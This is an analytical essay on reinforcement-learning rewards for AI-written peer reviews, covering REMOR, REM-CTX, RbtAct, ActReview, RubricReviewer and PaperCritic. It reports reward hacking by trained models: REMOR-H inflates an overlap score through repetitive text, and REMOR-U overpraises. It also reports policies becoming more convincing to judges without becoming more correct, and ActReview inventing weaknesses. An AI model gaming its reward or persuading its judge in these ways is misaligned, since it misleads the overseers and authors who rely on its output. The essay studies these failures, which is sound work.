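Review C contains no criticism, praise or suggestions. Its aspect scores come from sentences that the classifiers take for comments on methods, results and importance. The two sets of weights give these rewards and GRPO advantages:

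| | Equal weights | Advantage | Human-aligned weights | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 2.13 | +0.92 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| Review B | 1.93 | +0.47 | 0.32 | −0.78 |
| Review C | 1.11 | −1.39 | 0.97 | +1.41 |

Under the human-aligned weights, Review C scores more than twice as high as the others. METEOR contributes 0.95 of its 0.97. Training would make restatements like Review C more likely and reviews like the other two less likely. Review B comes last because it has fewer suggestions than Review A.

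Equal weights improve the ranking by putting the restatement last, but the generic review still comes first. METEOR now hardly matters, because the 0.08 gap between Review C and the others is tiny compared with the differences in aspects. Although both rewards combine nine scores, the human-aligned reward mostly measures overlap with the paper, and the equal-weight reward mostly measures the number of aspects per sentence.

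### What the two models learned

Both models started from a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Taechoyotin and Acuna first fine-tuned it on about 1,700 human reviews, with reasoning added by Claude Sonnet 3.7. These reviews were the top 10% of their ICLR reviews by equal-weight reward, so the reward shaped the training examples before GRPO used it directly. The table gives average scores on about 5,500 ICLR submissions.

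| | Criticism | Praise | Suggestions | METEOR | Equal-weight reward | Human-aligned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 0.212 | 0.129 | 0.175 | 0.026 | 1.654 | 0.285 |
| Untrained model | 0.026 | 0.116 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 1.317 | 0.283 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.231 | 0.263 | 0.233 | 0.022 | 2.349 | 0.276 |
| REMOR-U | 0.310 | 0.605 | 0.548 | 0.034 | 3.884 | 0.470 |
| REMOR-H | 0.169 | 0.333 | 0.378 | 0.063 | 2.614 | 0.670 |

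Fine-tuning on the selected reviews produced about 40% of the rise in equal-weight reward from the untrained model to REMOR-U, and GRPO produced the rest.

REMOR-H changed much as its reward weights would predict. Its METEOR score nearly tripled after fine-tuning and now makes up about four fifths of the human-aligned reward. Suggestions and remarks on importance, the only aspects with more than a very small weight, also rose clearly. Criticism fell from 0.231 to 0.169, below the human level.

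When Taechoyotin and Acuna read the reviews, they found REMOR-H's too long, redundant and hard to understand as a whole. They blame an excessive focus on METEOR. This fits the formula, which barely penalizes repetition, and repetition often adds matches. They found REMOR-U's reviews direct and concise and preferred that model, even though REMOR-H's reward was the one named after human preferences. This is a clear case of reward hacking, because REMOR-H raised the overlap score without making the reviews more relevant to a reader.

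A sample pair in REMOR shows the difference between specific and generic criticism. A human reviewer of a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs noticed that the training objective lacked a KL divergence term, and asked what would stop the network from setting its noise to zero. REMOR-H's review of the same paper called the method somewhat incremental and asked for more experiments with other models and datasets. The human review had the higher reward, but finding the missing term could have contributed almost nothing to it, because criticism has a weight of 0.01.

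REMOR-U's reviews have a different weakness, which is too much praise. Its reward gives praise and criticism equal weight, and praise was apparently easier to increase. Human reviewers of the ICLR papers wrote more criticism than praise, but REMOR-U wrote nearly twice as much praise as criticism, and almost five times as much praise as the humans did. On a second set of papers, from ACL 2017 and NeurIPS 2019, it scored 0.466 on praise and 0.273 on criticism, compared with 0.244 and 0.161 for human reviewers. Taechoyotin and Acuna wanted to fix the shallow and overpraising reviews of general-purpose models. Their reward did increase criticism, but nothing in it limited praise.

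### Twice the human reward

Taechoyotin and Acuna report that on the ICLR papers, REMOR-U's equal-weight reward and REMOR-H's human-aligned reward are each 2.35 times the average for human reviews. On the second set, REMOR-H's ratio rises to 4.7, while REMOR-U's falls to 1.9.

These figures measure how well GRPO increased the reward it was trained to increase. Human reviewers had no reason to put four aspects into each sentence or to repeat the paper's vocabulary. Even the untrained DeepSeek model beat human reviewers on the human-aligned reward, scoring 0.529 on the second set compared with their 0.306.

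Taechoyotin and Acuna also conclude that REMOR avoids the "long tail" of low-quality human reviews. Here too, low quality means low reward, so the tail could include a short review that reports only one fatal error. Severin and colleagues warn against reading their own categories this way, since brief reviews are not necessarily superficial and a very poor paper may not need a long one.

No human raters compared the trained models' reviews with human ones, and Taechoyotin and Acuna say that experts should do so in a blinded test. The contest votes are the closest substitute and do not support the equal-weight reward. On the second set of papers, the reward scores human reviews (1.762) above MAMORX's (1.658), but voters overwhelmingly preferred MAMORX's. REMOR-U may still write better reviews than REMOR-H, but the evidence for this is the designers' reading of samples.

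Wu and colleagues describe REMOR as learning to write reviews better aligned with human preferences. The fitted weights were meant to achieve this, but REMOR's designers rejected the model trained on them.

### Rewards for agreeing with supplied notes

REM-CTX, published in April 2026, keeps REMOR's nine scores with equal weights and gives the policy two extra texts. One is Claude Sonnet 4's description of the paper's figures. The other is an assessment of the paper's novelty. A language model chooses search terms, a program retrieves similar articles from the Semantic Scholar database, and language models compare them with the paper and summarise the result. The policy, Qwen3-8B, can't see images or search for literature itself, so these texts give it information that REMOR lacked.

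Two added rewards encourage the policy to use the notes. A classifier reads each sentence of the review together with one of the notes, and decides whether the sentence is relevant to the note's subject and whether it is consistent with what the note says. If $S_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of relevant sentences and $S_{\text{con}}$ the relevant sentences that are also consistent, the agreement reward is

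$$\text{Corresp} = \begin{cases} |S_{\text{con}}|\,/\,|S_{\text{rel}}| & \text{if there is a relevant sentence} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The full reward adds the nine scores, the agreement reward for figures, the agreement reward for novelty and a format reward for writing out reasoning first.

A review that never mentions the figures gets 0 for figure agreement, which encourages the policy to mention them. But a review whose only remark on the figures repeats part of the description gets the full 1. Further remarks can't raise that score, and any that disagree with the description lower it. A review with five remarks on the figures, four of which agree with the description, gets 0.8.

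The reward also assumes that the notes are right. Suppose the novelty assessment calls a method new because the search missed an older paper. A review that cites the older paper conflicts with the assessment and loses reward, even though an editor needs to know about that paper. Useful criticism of a figure may also lose reward. *REM-CTX* defines a consistent sentence as one that doesn't conflict with the note, but in the instructions for labelling the classifier's training data, the test is whether the sentence is "drawn from" the note. A remark that a graph omits the error bars may be neither drawn from the note describing the graph nor in conflict with it, and the instructions have no category for that.

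The classifiers, trained on labels from a commercial language model, reached a weighted F1 of 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty. Their mistakes matter most for reviews with only one relevant sentence, where a single wrong label switches the reward between 0 and 1. With eight relevant sentences, a wrong "conflicting" label would lower it by an eighth of a point. If the aspect scores vary by only about a tenth between reviews of one paper, these errors could dominate the GRPO advantages.

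### Whether the agreement rewards worked

*REM-CTX* reports the highest overall quality among seven systems, but overall quality is again measured by the nine scores used in training. Systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored relatively well on criticism, examples, methods and suggestions and poorly on praise, importance, presentation and results. A person might prefer that mixture, but overall quality weights all nine scores equally. The evaluation covers all 234 papers in the dataset, and *REM-CTX* describes no separate training set, so the policy may have trained on some or all of them.

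The 24 physics papers are a further problem because REM-CTX uses REMOR's aspect classifiers, and Severin and colleagues excluded physics from the sentences they coded. Quality scores were significantly lower for biology papers than for computer science papers, which *REM-CTX* attributes to the large share of computer science in the training data.

To test the two agreement rewards, *REM-CTX* compares the full system with variants that lack one or both.

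| Agreement rewards included | Figure agreement | Novelty agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Figures only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Novelty only | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Novelty agreement is highest, at 0.58, with neither reward, and adding the novelty reward alone lowers it to 0.52. These figures contradict the conclusion in *REM-CTX* that each reward steers the model towards its own target.

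Figure agreement is highest with both rewards, but most of the gain comes from the novelty reward. Adding the novelty reward raises figure agreement by 0.04 and adding the figure reward raises it by 0.02, whether or not the other reward is present. These differences are small and have no stated margins of error, so they may be mostly noise.

It is also unclear what the comparison varied. *REM-CTX* says that all four variants were trained under identical conditions for seven epochs, but also that the test only removed notes from the input, without retraining. If there was no retraining, the table would show the effect of giving the model the notes, not the effect of the rewards.

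The untrained Qwen3-8B scored higher on novelty agreement than the trained system. Its reviews were mainly summaries with some high-level strengths and weaknesses, so it could agree with the notes by restating them. When the trained model's private reasoning is scored along with its review, its agreement matches or exceeds Qwen's. *REM-CTX* interprets this as a sign that the model uses the notes in its reasoning and then writes a more critical review that may conflict with them. That would be good reviewing, but the agreement reward discourages it.

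### Less criticism during training

Criticism was the only score that fell during training, while METEOR and methods rose. *REM-CTX* finds that criticism was negatively correlated with novelty agreement across the training epochs, and infers that the model criticised less because this improved agreement. A reward for agreement could well have this effect, because a policy risks contradicting the assessment when it criticises a paper's originality but not when it repeats the assessment.

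But the correlation is weak evidence for that explanation. Over seven epochs, a score that falls steadily will be negatively correlated with every score that rises steadily, whatever the cause. Criticism was also negatively correlated with praise, importance and results, any of which could have displaced it. A sentence such as "the results are interesting and important for the field" might count for all three, while a plain objection might count for only one or two aspects. Weighting the aspects equally would then still give praise a higher reward than criticism.

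REMOR-U was trained on the same nine scores without the agreement rewards, and its criticism rose from 0.231 after fine-tuning to 0.310 after GRPO. This fits the agreement rewards having caused the fall in criticism in REM-CTX, but the comparison is only partial. The two systems also differ in their base model and training papers, and REMOR-U began GRPO after fine-tuning on reviews with plenty of criticism.

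*REM-CTX* suggests grouping related scores in future rewards. If praise, importance and results shared one weight, a complimentary sentence could no longer be rewarded three times, and criticism would make up a larger share of the total. Training would then encourage critical sentences more, but the classifier would still give "the experiments are insufficient" the same credit as a sentence pointing out that the baseline had less data.

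## RbtAct and ActReview: author responses and rubrics as the standard

None of the scores in REMOR and REM-CTX depends on whether the paper's authors could use a criticism. Rebuttals give some evidence of this, since authors may respond to one comment by running a new experiment and to another only by defending the paper as it stands. *RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference as a training signal for a system called RbtAct. A team with some of the same members later built ActReview, which uses rebuttals to write rubrics, the weighted lists of requirements that a judge model scores one by one.

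### From replies to ordered pairs

GPT-5 split the weaknesses and questions in ICLR 2024 reviews into segments, each covering a single concern. A program matched some segments to passages of the rebuttal using explicit markers such as "W1", and a language model matched the others by meaning. Wu and colleagues dropped uncertain matches and unanswered segments, which left 75,542 matched segments from 4,825 papers. On a sample of 944 segments, the automatic matches reached an F1 of 0.91 against human matches.

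GPT-5 also labeled each segment with one of seven topics, such as experiments, theory or writing, and assigned each reply to one of five impact categories, ordered from most change to least.

| What the authors did in reply | Share of segments |
|---|---|
| Reported a concrete revision | 44.3% |
| Promised a specific revision | 10.0% |
| Promised vaguely to revise | 2.7% |
| Defended the paper without changing it | 41.1% |
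| Deflected or reframed the point | 1.8% |

Two segments can form a training pair if they concern the same paper and topic but fall into different categories, and the one in the higher category wins. For example, if two comments concern experiments, one that led the authors to add a table beats one they only argued against.

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a single comment on a requested topic. They then trained it on 21,822 pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward score. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss is

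$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket rises to 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63.

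The loss depends only on the difference between the two comments, as with advantages in GRPO. It would fall by the same amount if the loser became four times less likely and the winner's probability did not change. Wu and colleagues add a tenth of the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winner, mainly to keep the model on the requested topic, but this also discourages the model from lowering the loser's probability without raising the winner's.

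RbtAct learned only from comments that human reviewers had written, so it could not discover an exploit during training and then repeat it, as a policy trained by GRPO can. It can still learn features unrelated to quality, because DPO strengthens whatever distinguishes preferred comments from rejected ones.

### How people and a judge rated RbtAct

Three experienced reviewers rated comments on 50 ICLR 2025 papers from 1 to 5. GPT-5-chat rated comments on 105 papers in the same way.

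| | Actionability (people) | Actionability (judge) | Specificity (people) | Groundedness (people) | Helpfulness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbtAct | 3.46 | 3.38 | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Fine-tuning only | 3.28 | 3.18 | 4.01 | 4.16 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5-chat | 3.38 | 3.28 | 4.04 | 4.35 | 4.47 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 3.27 | 3.23 | 3.96 | 4.28 | 4.21 |

The comparison with fine-tuning alone isolates the effect of the pairs. In the human ratings, training on the pairs raised actionability, the quality it targeted, by a modest but statistically significant 0.18 points (p = 0.018), while helpfulness hardly changed.

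RbtAct's lead over GPT-5-chat on actionability is not significant (p = 0.28), and people found GPT-5-chat's comments significantly more helpful. When the judge compared the two systems directly, RbtAct won 60 of 105 comparisons (57.1%), which could easily happen by chance if the systems were equal. Still, matching GPT-5-chat on actionability is a good result for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

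One control experiment casts doubt on the judge's groundedness scores, which are supposed to measure how well the paper under review supports a comment. Wu and colleagues built a baseline that copies a human comment on the requested topic from the training data, but about a different paper. The judge gave these copied comments 3.80 out of 5 for groundedness, compared with 4.05 for RbtAct's comments. Some comments fit many papers, but the gap would presumably be wider if the judge reliably checked comments against the paper.

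### Requests that authors can easily grant

Wu and colleagues warn that rebuttals show only how authors react during the review period, and that they can contain "strategic promises or deferrals". Authors want their paper accepted, and promises are easy to make. In about 31% of the training pairs, the preferred comment had led only to a promise, while the authors had defended against or deflected the other comment. Even the top category depends on the authors' word, since GPT-5 labelled the reply and did not compare versions of the paper.

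The ordering also favours requests that are easy to grant over objections that no revision can fix. Authors can add a missing dataset within the review period. If a reviewer shows that the central idea cannot work, they can only defend it, deflect or withdraw. Suppose one reviewer of the invented paper points out that the baseline had less training data, as in Review B, and another asks for results on one more dataset. The authors add the dataset. They also retrain the baseline on equal data, and two outcomes are possible:

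- The improvement survives. The authors report the new result, both comments fall into the top category, and the two do not form a pair.
- The improvement disappears. The authors may prefer to defend the original comparison, and the request for another dataset then wins the pair.

In this example, the remark about the baseline never beats the routine request, and it loses when it matters most. It could still beat other comments, such as one based on a misreading.

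When authors defend a paper without changing it, the reviewer may have been wrong, or may have been right about a flaw the authors cannot fix. Training against mistaken criticisms is useful and may account for much of RbtAct's benefit. But both cases get the same label, so the policy learns to avoid raising fatal flaws as well as misreading the paper.

The reply data fit this concern. Authors reported a concrete revision for 61% of comments on presentation and 55% of those on writing, but for only 33% of those on theory or novelty. Wu and colleagues form pairs only within a topic, so an easy request about wording is never paired with an objection to a proof, but easy and hard requests on the same topic can still be paired. They also point out that about half of the comments on major issues led to a concrete revision or a specific plan. However, they count every topic except writing and presentation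 as major, which puts a request for one more dataset in the same category as an invalid experiment.

### A rubric for each weakness

*ACTREVIEW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite about 40,000 reviewer comments, with the rebuttal as background, rather than ranking comments by the reply they received. Each rewrite has a diagnostic claim, which states what is wrong, and a suggestion, which states what to revise, where, how and with what expected outcome. Human checkers accepted 84.8% of 500 sampled rewrites.

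The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, was fine-tuned on 90% of the examples and trained with GRPO on the rest. Its input includes a label for one of 17 types of weakness, such as "insufficient or narrow experimental evaluation", so the policy does not have to select the type of problem itself.

Ma and colleagues prepared the rubrics before GRPO began, in three steps for each combination of paper and weakness:

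1. The fine-tuned model writes several answers with different amounts of randomness, which reveals its typical failures, such as generic advice or unsupported claims.
2. A reference answer and an answer by GPT-5.4 join the pool as good examples.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the pool, the reviewer's original comment and excerpts from the paper. It then writes a rubric that penalises the failures it found and rewards the strengths of the good answers.

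The rubric contains hard constraints, such as not mentioning the rebuttal, and requirements with weights that add up to 1. During GRPO, GPT-5.4 reads one requirement at a time and scores the policy's output on it from 1 (not satisfied) to 5 (fully satisfied). If $w_j$ is the weight of requirement $j$ and $s_j$ its score, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output violates a hard constraint} \\ \sum_j w_j\, \dfrac{s_j - 1}{4} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

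Consider two suggestions for the invented paper. One reads "add experiments on more datasets", and the other reads "retrain the baseline on the same data and report the result beside the current one". A fixed rubric might ask whether the suggestion recommends stronger empirical validation and whether it is relevant to the weakness. Both suggestions could get a 5 on each point and therefore the full reward of 1. A rubric for this particular weakness might look like this:

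| Requirement | Weight | "Add experiments" | "Retrain the baseline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the baseline had less training data | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Asks the authors to retrain it on equal data | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Says where the new result belongs | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Explains what the result would show | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Reward** | | **0.10** | **0.90** |

Under the fixed rubric, the equal rewards would cancel in GRPO, whereas the specific rubric separates the two suggestions clearly.

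The published examples differ in the same way. For a paper on point clouds, the generic rubric calls for broader empirical validation. The specific rubric calls for a synthetic experiment that varies curvature or sharp edges, at least one concrete metric, and a place in the paper for the results.

A specific rubric also lets the judge check some facts without reading the paper. The prompt for scoring requirements contains only the requirement and the policy's output. If the policy wrote that the baseline had "more" data, the judge could still mark it down because the rubric specifies "less". But if the policy directs the authors to a section that does not exist, the judge may well accept it as a precise location. The rubrics treat invented content as a violation, but in the version of the score that Ma and colleagues use for evaluation, a fixed program checks the hard constraints, and it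 can find a missing heading much more easily than an invented result.

The rubric also limits which discoveries can earn a reward. Suppose the policy notices a serious flaw that the reviewer missed, such as test examples that also appear in the training data. This flaw may fit the same weakness label, but the policy would score close to 0 for finding it because it satisfies none of the requirements about the baseline. Because the rubrics stay fixed during GRPO, they cover the failures of the fine-tuned model but not new ones that the policy develops later.

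### Comparing three judge rewards

Ma and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with three different rewards, all of which rely on GPT-5.4 as the judge:

- **Direct scoring:** the judge reads excerpts from the paper and scores the output from 0 to 5. It scores claims on technical accuracy and overall quality, and suggestions on actionability and overall quality.
- **Fixed rubric:** the judge reads the same excerpts and scores five general qualities, with the same wording for every paper.
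- **Rubric per instance:** the judge scores the requirements written for that paper and weakness.

GPT-5.4 also scored the results.

| Training | Claims: technical accuracy | Claims: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, direct scoring | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
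| GRPO, rubric per instance | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the fixed rubric barely changed the fine-tuned model's performance, which fell slightly on three of the four measures. This is probably because all eight outputs in a group get similar scores on the rubric's general questions, so the small differences between them are mostly noise, which GRPO magnifies.

Direct scoring also uses general questions, but it worked much better. This may be because the four qualities in its prompt are the four columns of the table, so the model was trained on the test criteria with the same judge. The per-instance rubric had no such advantage and still scored higher on all four, which makes its lead more convincing. But the three rewards also differ in the judge's input and the number of scores it gives, so the whole gain can't be attributed to specificity.

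No people rated the outputs produced with the two alternative rewards, and GPT-5.4 was used in almost every stage. It rewrote the training examples, contributed answers to the pool, wrote the rubrics, assigned the rewards and graded the outcome. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying so heavily on one model. However, human annotators and Claude, which had no part in the training, largely agreed with GPT-5.4 when they compared the final system with other systems.

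A better test of the reward is a human evaluation of 175 cases from 2025 and 2026 papers. Independent reviewers identified the weaknesses without seeing the original reviews or rebuttals. Two annotators then rated each system's output from 0 to 2 and recorded technical errors.

| | Fine-tuning only | After GRPO with the rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness is real | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| Technically correct | 1.61 | 1.66 |
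| Suggestion would resolve the weakness | 1.51 | 1.70 |
| Useful to the authors | 1.61 | 1.68 |
| Any technical error | 29.1% | 28.0% |
| Severe technical error | 9.7% | 6.3% |

The clearest gain is in how well the suggestions resolve the weakness. The policy barely improved at naming a real weakness, which is understandable because the input already contains the type of weakness. The number of outputs with severe errors fell from 17 to 11, which is encouraging but a small drop in absolute terms.

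The trained policy scored about the same as GPT-5.1 with the same output format on real weaknesses (1.68 versus 1.67) and much higher on resolving them (1.70 versus 1.23). But it presented one possible revision as strictly necessary in 17.1% of cases, versus 5.7% for GPT-5.1. The fine-tuned model had done this even more often (19.4%), so the tendency probably comes from the training examples, each of which draws on the one solution the authors chose.

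The preference for fixable problems also remains. Ma and colleagues' main benchmark includes only comments that led authors to take concrete action, which they say excludes irreparable flaws and fundamental disputes about novelty. On 50 harder cases, where the authors' reply had not fully dealt with the criticism, the policy went beyond the reply or rejected it 66% of the time. The policy can therefore improve on the authors' solutions, but the test still requires it to propose one.

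### Declining to criticise

A reviewer should sometimes answer that a paper does not have a given weakness. All of ActReview's training examples come from weaknesses that reviewers had raised, so "None" was never the right answer in training, although the policy's instructions allowed it.

In one test, Ma and colleagues paired benchmark papers with weakness labels that no reviewer had raised. They had GPT-5.4 read each full paper and kept only the 360 pairs where it judged the weakness absent. The table's first results column covers 1,000 cases where a reviewer had raised the weakness, and the other two cover the 360 pairs.

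| | Makes a claim when the weakness is present | Declines when it is absent | Invents a weakness when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 95.0% | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.1% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.7% | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| ActReview, fine-tuning only | 96.2% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| ActReview after GRPO | 95.4% | 78.3% | 21.7% |

The 21.7% error rate means that the final policy invented a weakness in 78 of the 360 cases. In one of those 78, where the label concerned formatting and figures, the policy wrote that a table lacked consistent axis labels. Tables don't have axes, but the criticism names a particular table and sounds like something a careful reviewer might write.

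ActReview had most of its advantage over the other systems before GRPO, which lowered its error rate by a further 7 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to hold back from the hard constraints against unsupported claims. It could not have learned this directly from the reward, because every rubric describes a weakness that a reviewer had raised, and an output of "None" would satisfy few or none of the rubric's requirements. The policy also wrote fewer claims per case after GRPO (1.24, down from 1.74), so it may just have become less likely to make claims in general.

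An error rate of 21.7% would matter a great deal in a full review, where the policy has to check all 17 labels. If a paper had weaknesses under 4 of them, the policy would on average flag 3.8 of those and wrongly flag 2.8 of the other 13, so about two in five of the labels it flagged would be false alarms.

The real rate could be higher or lower. Most of the absent labels came from categories unrelated to anything the reviewers had raised, which makes them easier to dismiss. But in a human check of 29 cases, two judgments differed from GPT-5.4's, so some of the "invented" weaknesses may be real.

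### RubricReviewer: questions that guide the writing

In *RubricReviewer* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a "rubric" is a question that a review should answer, such as whether the method is sufficiently new. These questions guide the writing, and no judge scores them during training. The model, based on Phi-4, learned by supervised fine-tuning to refine the list of questions, answer each one and then give a rating and a decision.

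The questions come from three sources. Forty general questions, used for every paper, come from human reviews in the DeepReview-13K dataset. Others come from public reviews of the paper's most central references. Language models that read the manuscript and search the literature propose the rest, and the trained model then refines these proposals.

On 200 ICLR 2025 papers, RubricReviewer's questions covered 80.5% of those implicit in the human reviews, compared with 45.7% for the best other system. Coverage fell to 25.1% without the forty general questions, but stayed above 78% when either of the other sources was removed. Most of the coverage therefore depended on these fixed questions, whereas a fixed rubric did not help ActReview.

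The two results are compatible because the lists serve different purposes. When a model writes a review, a general question such as "are the baselines fair?" prompts it to check something it might have skipped. When a judge scores finished reviews, nearly every competent one meets a general requirement, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

Guo and colleagues measured coverage without penalizing additional points. Their system asked 53.8 questions per paper, while the others asked between 7.7 and 13.5, so much of its lead may come from asking more questions. RubricReviewer also reached the same verdict as the human reviewers, for overlapping reasons, on 38.4% of the human questions. This figure fell to 27.8% when the model wrote its reviews without the questions.

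### Convincing a judge without being more correct

A policy trained on a judge's rewards may learn to persuade the judge without becoming more accurate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports this for models trained through self-play against a judge that has no reference answer. A program could check the final answers against a hidden key, so the judge's verdicts could be compared with the truth. The models did not become more correct, but their wrong answers became more convincing.

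Adding judges helped little. A panel of models from three families accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, but it still passed 55% of the wrong answers that had fooled the original judge. Training directly against the panel did not solve the problem either.

A reference answer seems to change this. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the judges had the correct answers to short factual questions. In a check of 200 outputs, half from before reinforcement learning and half from after, no judge accepted an answer that people considered wrong. The sample is small, and comparing a short answer with the right one is easy.

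Reviews fall somewhere between these cases. ReviewRL's judge has a reference review for the generated review to beat, but the reference doesn't establish whether a different criticism is true. ActReview's direct scoring uses no reference, though the judge can consult excerpts from the paper. A rubric written for one weakness is a partial answer key. The judge can compare the central claim with it, but on details outside the rubric, such as the location of a problem or the practicality of a suggested experiment, the judge can be persuaded as easily as in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

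Moral dilemmas are more like reviews than factual questions are, because neither dilemmas nor reviews often have a single right answer. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on such dilemmas, with the model itself judging which of two arguments was better. Its judgements of argument quality resembled those of human annotators. After training, the model wrote more in the style that the judge rewarded, was more decisive, and was less affected by the order of the options. But it was still sycophantic, tending to agree with the user, and still sensitive to how a dilemma was framed.

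This result weakens a common defence of judge rewards, that the judge agrees with people. Ma et al. and Wu et al. both offer such agreement as evidence for their judges. Agreement shows that the judge and the human raters respond to similar qualities, but raters who compare two reviews without studying the paper closely may be responding to the same persuasive wording as the judge.

No experiment on reviews has measured persuasion as directly as the one with the hidden answer key, because no key lists every valid criticism of a paper. The nearest evidence is ActReview's human evaluation of the 175 new cases. During GRPO, the ratings for resolving the weakness rose clearly, but the share of outputs with a technical error hardly changed. Severe errors did not increase, so there is no sign that the policy learned to present worse mistakes as good advice.

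## PaperCritic: rewarding individual criticisms that are sound

ActReview's rubrics score one weakness at a time, but only weaknesses that a reviewer had already raised. PaperCritic writes a list of criticisms of a whole paper. Its reward depends on whether each criticism is true and important, and on how many known problems the list covers. Ryu and colleagues combine these measures into one number for the whole review. A variant that rewarded each criticism separately performed worse.

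A model can reach a correct verdict through bad criticisms, so it matters to check the criticisms themselves. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two chatbot answers, critique them and pick the better one. When Gemini-2.5-pro picked the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time.

### What counts as a sound criticism

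Ryu and colleagues call each self-contained criticism a review point. A point is sound if its premises are correct according to the paper or to knowledge in the field. It is substantive if it raises a moderate to significant concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold.

These criteria came from seven AI researchers, who rated review points, explained their ratings and then gave interviews. Ryu and colleagues excluded explanations about novelty, clarity or helpfulness, so the definition covers only one part of a reviewer's job.

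A judge model scores each criticism's soundness as 0 (a premise is false), 1 (a premise can't be verified) or 2 (all premises are true), and only a 2 counts as sound. For substantiveness, the judge gives two scores from 0 to 3, one for how directly the criticism concerns a main claim and one for how much damage it would do if true. Both must be at least 2.

Review B's remark that the authors trained the baseline on less data would pass both tests. Replacing "less" with "more" would make it unsound. The criticism "The notation in Section 3 is inconsistent" may be true but would usually fail the severity test.

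### PaperSound-23K

The dataset, PaperSound-23K, contains 23,215 review points on 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the points, and Ryu and colleagues generated the rest with GPT-5.2 to cover concerns the reviewers might have missed. They removed points that didn't assess soundness or that cited other work, so PaperCritic gets little training in comparing a paper with the literature.

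GPT-5.2 extracted each paper's main claims and evidence, and GPT-5.4 scored every point. It rated 27% as both sound and substantive, 28% as sound but not substantive, and 45% as not sound. On the 226 criticisms mentioned in the first section, its soundness scores correlated with the experts' at 0.65, about as strongly as the experts' correlated with one another.

The points that passed both tests serve as references in training, and GPT-5.2 wrote 73% of them. GPT-5.4 judged about 52% of GPT-5.2's points sound and substantive, compared with 12% of the human ones. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since GPT-5.2 was instructed to raise well-grounded concerns about the main contributions. GPT-5.4 may also favour the reasoning of a closely related model. Ryu and colleagues report GPT-5.4's agreement with experts only for all points combined, which can't rule this out.

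### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a review has $m$ points, of which $g$ are sound and substantive, and that together they match $k$ of the paper's $n$ reference points. The reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{g}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{k}{n}$$

$P$ is precision, the share of the review's points that are good. $R$ is recall, the share of known good points that the review covers. The reward is zero if either $P$ or $R$ is zero.

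Three invented reviews of a paper with five reference points show what each measure favours:

| | Good points | References covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe point | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A list of 20 points | 5 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Five chosen points | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Precision alone would favour the single safe point, and recall alone would favour the long list. F1 favours the five chosen points.

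F1 still rewards a lot of guessing. If every good point matches one new reference, $g = k$ and the formula simplifies to $2g/(m+n)$. Adding another point raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being good exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.45, close to PaperCritic's average, the policy gains by adding any point with more than about a 23% chance of being good. An author who has to answer every point might prefer a higher threshold.

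Ryu and colleagues trained versions of PaperCritic with parts of the reward removed or replaced. GPT-5.4 scored the results, and all figures are percentages.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Precision only | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the substantiveness check | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
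| Unmatched points count as errors | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

(F1 is calculated for each paper and then averaged, so it can be lower than the average precision and recall suggest.)

As expected, training on precision alone produced mostly good points but little coverage. Without the soundness check, the policy still covered about half of the references, but only 13% of its points were good. This is possible because the matcher, the model that compares points with references, checks only whether they express the same criticism, so a point can match a reference and still include a false premise.

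### Listing and repeating

The ablations don't include a policy trained on recall alone, but Wang and colleagues tried something similar with critiques of chatbot answers. When they rewarded recall of human critiques, the model wrote too many critiques. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

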